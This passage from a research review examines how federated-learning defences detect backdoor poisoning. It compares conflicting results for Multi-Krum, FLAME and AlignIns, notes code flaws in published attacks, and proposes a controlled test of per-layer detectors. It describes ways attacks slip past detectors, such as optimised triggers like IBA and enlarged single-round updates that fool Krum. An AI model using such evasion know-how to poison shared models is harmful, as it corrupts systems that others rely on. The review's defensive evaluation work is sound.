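Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector on CIFAR-10, but they gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. In rounds without attackers that number is zero, so Multi-Krum removes no updates and gets a perfect score.

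A second conflict concerns FLAME, which caught 99.8% of attackers in the re-test by Abacha and colleagues but 11.5% in BackFed, although both tests used ResNet-18, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and almost the same share of poisoned data. The number of attackers per round and the timing of the attack may explain the difference. Abacha and colleagues had four attackers among 20 clients in every round, starting from an untrained model. BackFed has an average of one attacker among ten clients per round, and the attack targets a model that has already converged. Honest updates may then mostly reflect differences between clients' data, which would make an attacker harder to find.

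The type of attack matters just as much. Krum limited attack success on CIFAR-10 to 5.1% when malicious clients sent ordinary updates over many rounds. When they sent enlarged updates in a single round, the rate was 75.8%, because these updates were close to one another and Krum chose among them. With trimmed mean, which discards extreme values for each parameter, attack success was 82.6% over many rounds and 0.8% in a single round.

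No detector stopped IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate triggers. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the malicious updates under IBA, yet the attack succeeded 100% of the time. This is partly because IBA's triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, a weakness that excluding malicious clients can't remove.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Most attacks add the trigger after the software has rescaled the picture, although a real attacker has to add it to the original. The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, allows pixel values outside the range that Dao and colleagues consider possible, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contains a faulty version of DeepSight that is worse at detecting malicious updates, so the attack looks stealthier than it is.

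BackFed cannot settle the conflict over AlignIns, because its detectors do not include AlignIns, FedGrad or FedSurrogate.

### Recurring weaknesses in evaluations

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning. About 30% used only MNIST, which the survey describes as intrinsically robust, and 40% used simple attacks. The survey's experiments cover attacks that reduce accuracy on all inputs, so they don't show how much these choices distort results for backdoors.

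Most research on backdoors still uses small images. Abacha and colleagues treat MNIST and Fashion-MNIST only as initial checks, but in their re-test, AlignIns failed on MNIST while keeping attack success at 0.18% on the harder CIFAR-100. A good result on a harder image dataset therefore doesn't guarantee one on an easier dataset, let alone on text or medical records.

Twenty clients that take part in every round might represent a group of hospitals or banks, but not phones. Khan and colleagues report that systems of devices have thousands to billions of clients, of which only a tiny fraction are selected in each round. With this selection, the number of attackers varies from round to round. Under BackFed's settings on CIFAR-10, about a third of rounds contain no attacker, so any client the server excludes in those rounds is honest. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the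 Wild* (2026) calls for realistic attacker participation and for metrics that account for the model's usefulness.

Developers often choose a new method's threshold on the same data they use to report results, which gives it an advantage over baselines that run with settings from other papers. Abacha and colleagues set FedSurrogate's restoring threshold to 0.4 after comparing five values on CIFAR-10 with 30% of malicious clients' data poisoned, as in their main test. At 0.3, the false-positive rate would have been about 15% instead of 3.7%. Xu and colleagues tried five pairs of limits for AlignIns on non-IID CIFAR-10, and the model classified the most triggered pictures correctly with the default pair. On CIFAR-100, looser limits did better against the centralised attack.

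Developers also choose which attacks to test. Neither the AlignIns paper nor the FedSurrogate paper tests A3FL or IBA, the two attacks with optimised triggers that were hardest to defend against in BackFed. Xu and colleagues test F3BA, which also optimises its trigger. Attacks developers design themselves are useful, but tend to target weaknesses the developers already know about.

A low attack success rate can make a defence look better than it is. In the re-test, DBA succeeded only 1.03% of the time against AlignIns, although AlignIns missed 65% of the attackers and excluded 42.2% of honest clients. DBA was weak in this setup even without a defence. Attack success can also be low because the model performs badly overall. RLR, which reverses the change to a parameter when clients disagree about the sign of that change, reduced attack success to 0.94% in the tests by Xu and colleagues. That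 is lower than the 1.78% of a perfect filter, but RLR's main-task accuracy without an attack was 59.87%, compared with 85.05% for plain averaging.

### A fair test of a per-layer check

To find out whether scoring layers separately helps, researchers need to run the same detector on different parts of the same updates:

| Version | What the detector scores | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
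| Whole update | All layers joined into one list | The baseline |
| Separate layers | Each layer, with the scores then combined | The effect of separating the layers |
| Selected layers | The five layers with the most disagreement | The effect of using fewer layers |
| Random layers | Five layers chosen at random | Whether selection by disagreement matters |

The following should stay the same in all four versions:

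- the network, starting model, number of rounds and division of data among clients;
- the trigger, the share of poisoned data, and the number and timing of attackers;
- the number of passes over the data, which should also be equal for honest and malicious clients in at least one test;
- everything that happens after detection, including clipping, noise and the weights in the average;
- the false-positive rate in rounds without attackers.

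The last condition requires different thresholds for different versions. Otherwise, a per-layer check that excludes any client with a flagged layer might catch more attackers than a whole-update check simply because it flags more clients. Researchers could set each version's threshold to exclude, say, 5% of honest clients on one set of data splits, then measure detection on others.

Lin and colleagues came close to this design when they compared FLD with its whole-model version. But without false-positive rates, it is unclear whether the two versions excluded the same number of honest clients.

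The attacks should include one that changes a few layers strongly and one that changes many layers slightly, since each favours a different way of combining scores. Tests that assume the attacker knows the defence should use a separate attack against each version, because an update designed to evade a whole-update check may be easy to detect layer by layer, and vice versa. For optimised triggers, researchers should also measure how often the trigger fools a model trained only by honest clients.

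Repeated runs need new data splits. A test with 16 honest clients and 100 rounds produces 1,600 decisions about honest updates, but those updates come from only 16 datasets. If the server excludes the same unusual client in every round, the false-positive rate is 6.25%, but another split might have no such client.

Researchers could investigate the AlignIns conflict in a similar way, using the published AlignIns code. Starting from the original setup, they could change the network, the poisoned share, the number of rounds, the number of passes by malicious clients and the trigger, one at a time. This would take five additional runs for each data split but miss causes that work only in combination. Testing every combination would take 32 runs per split. A smaller first step would be to repeat the re-test with two passes for malicious clients instead of five, once with clipping and once without.
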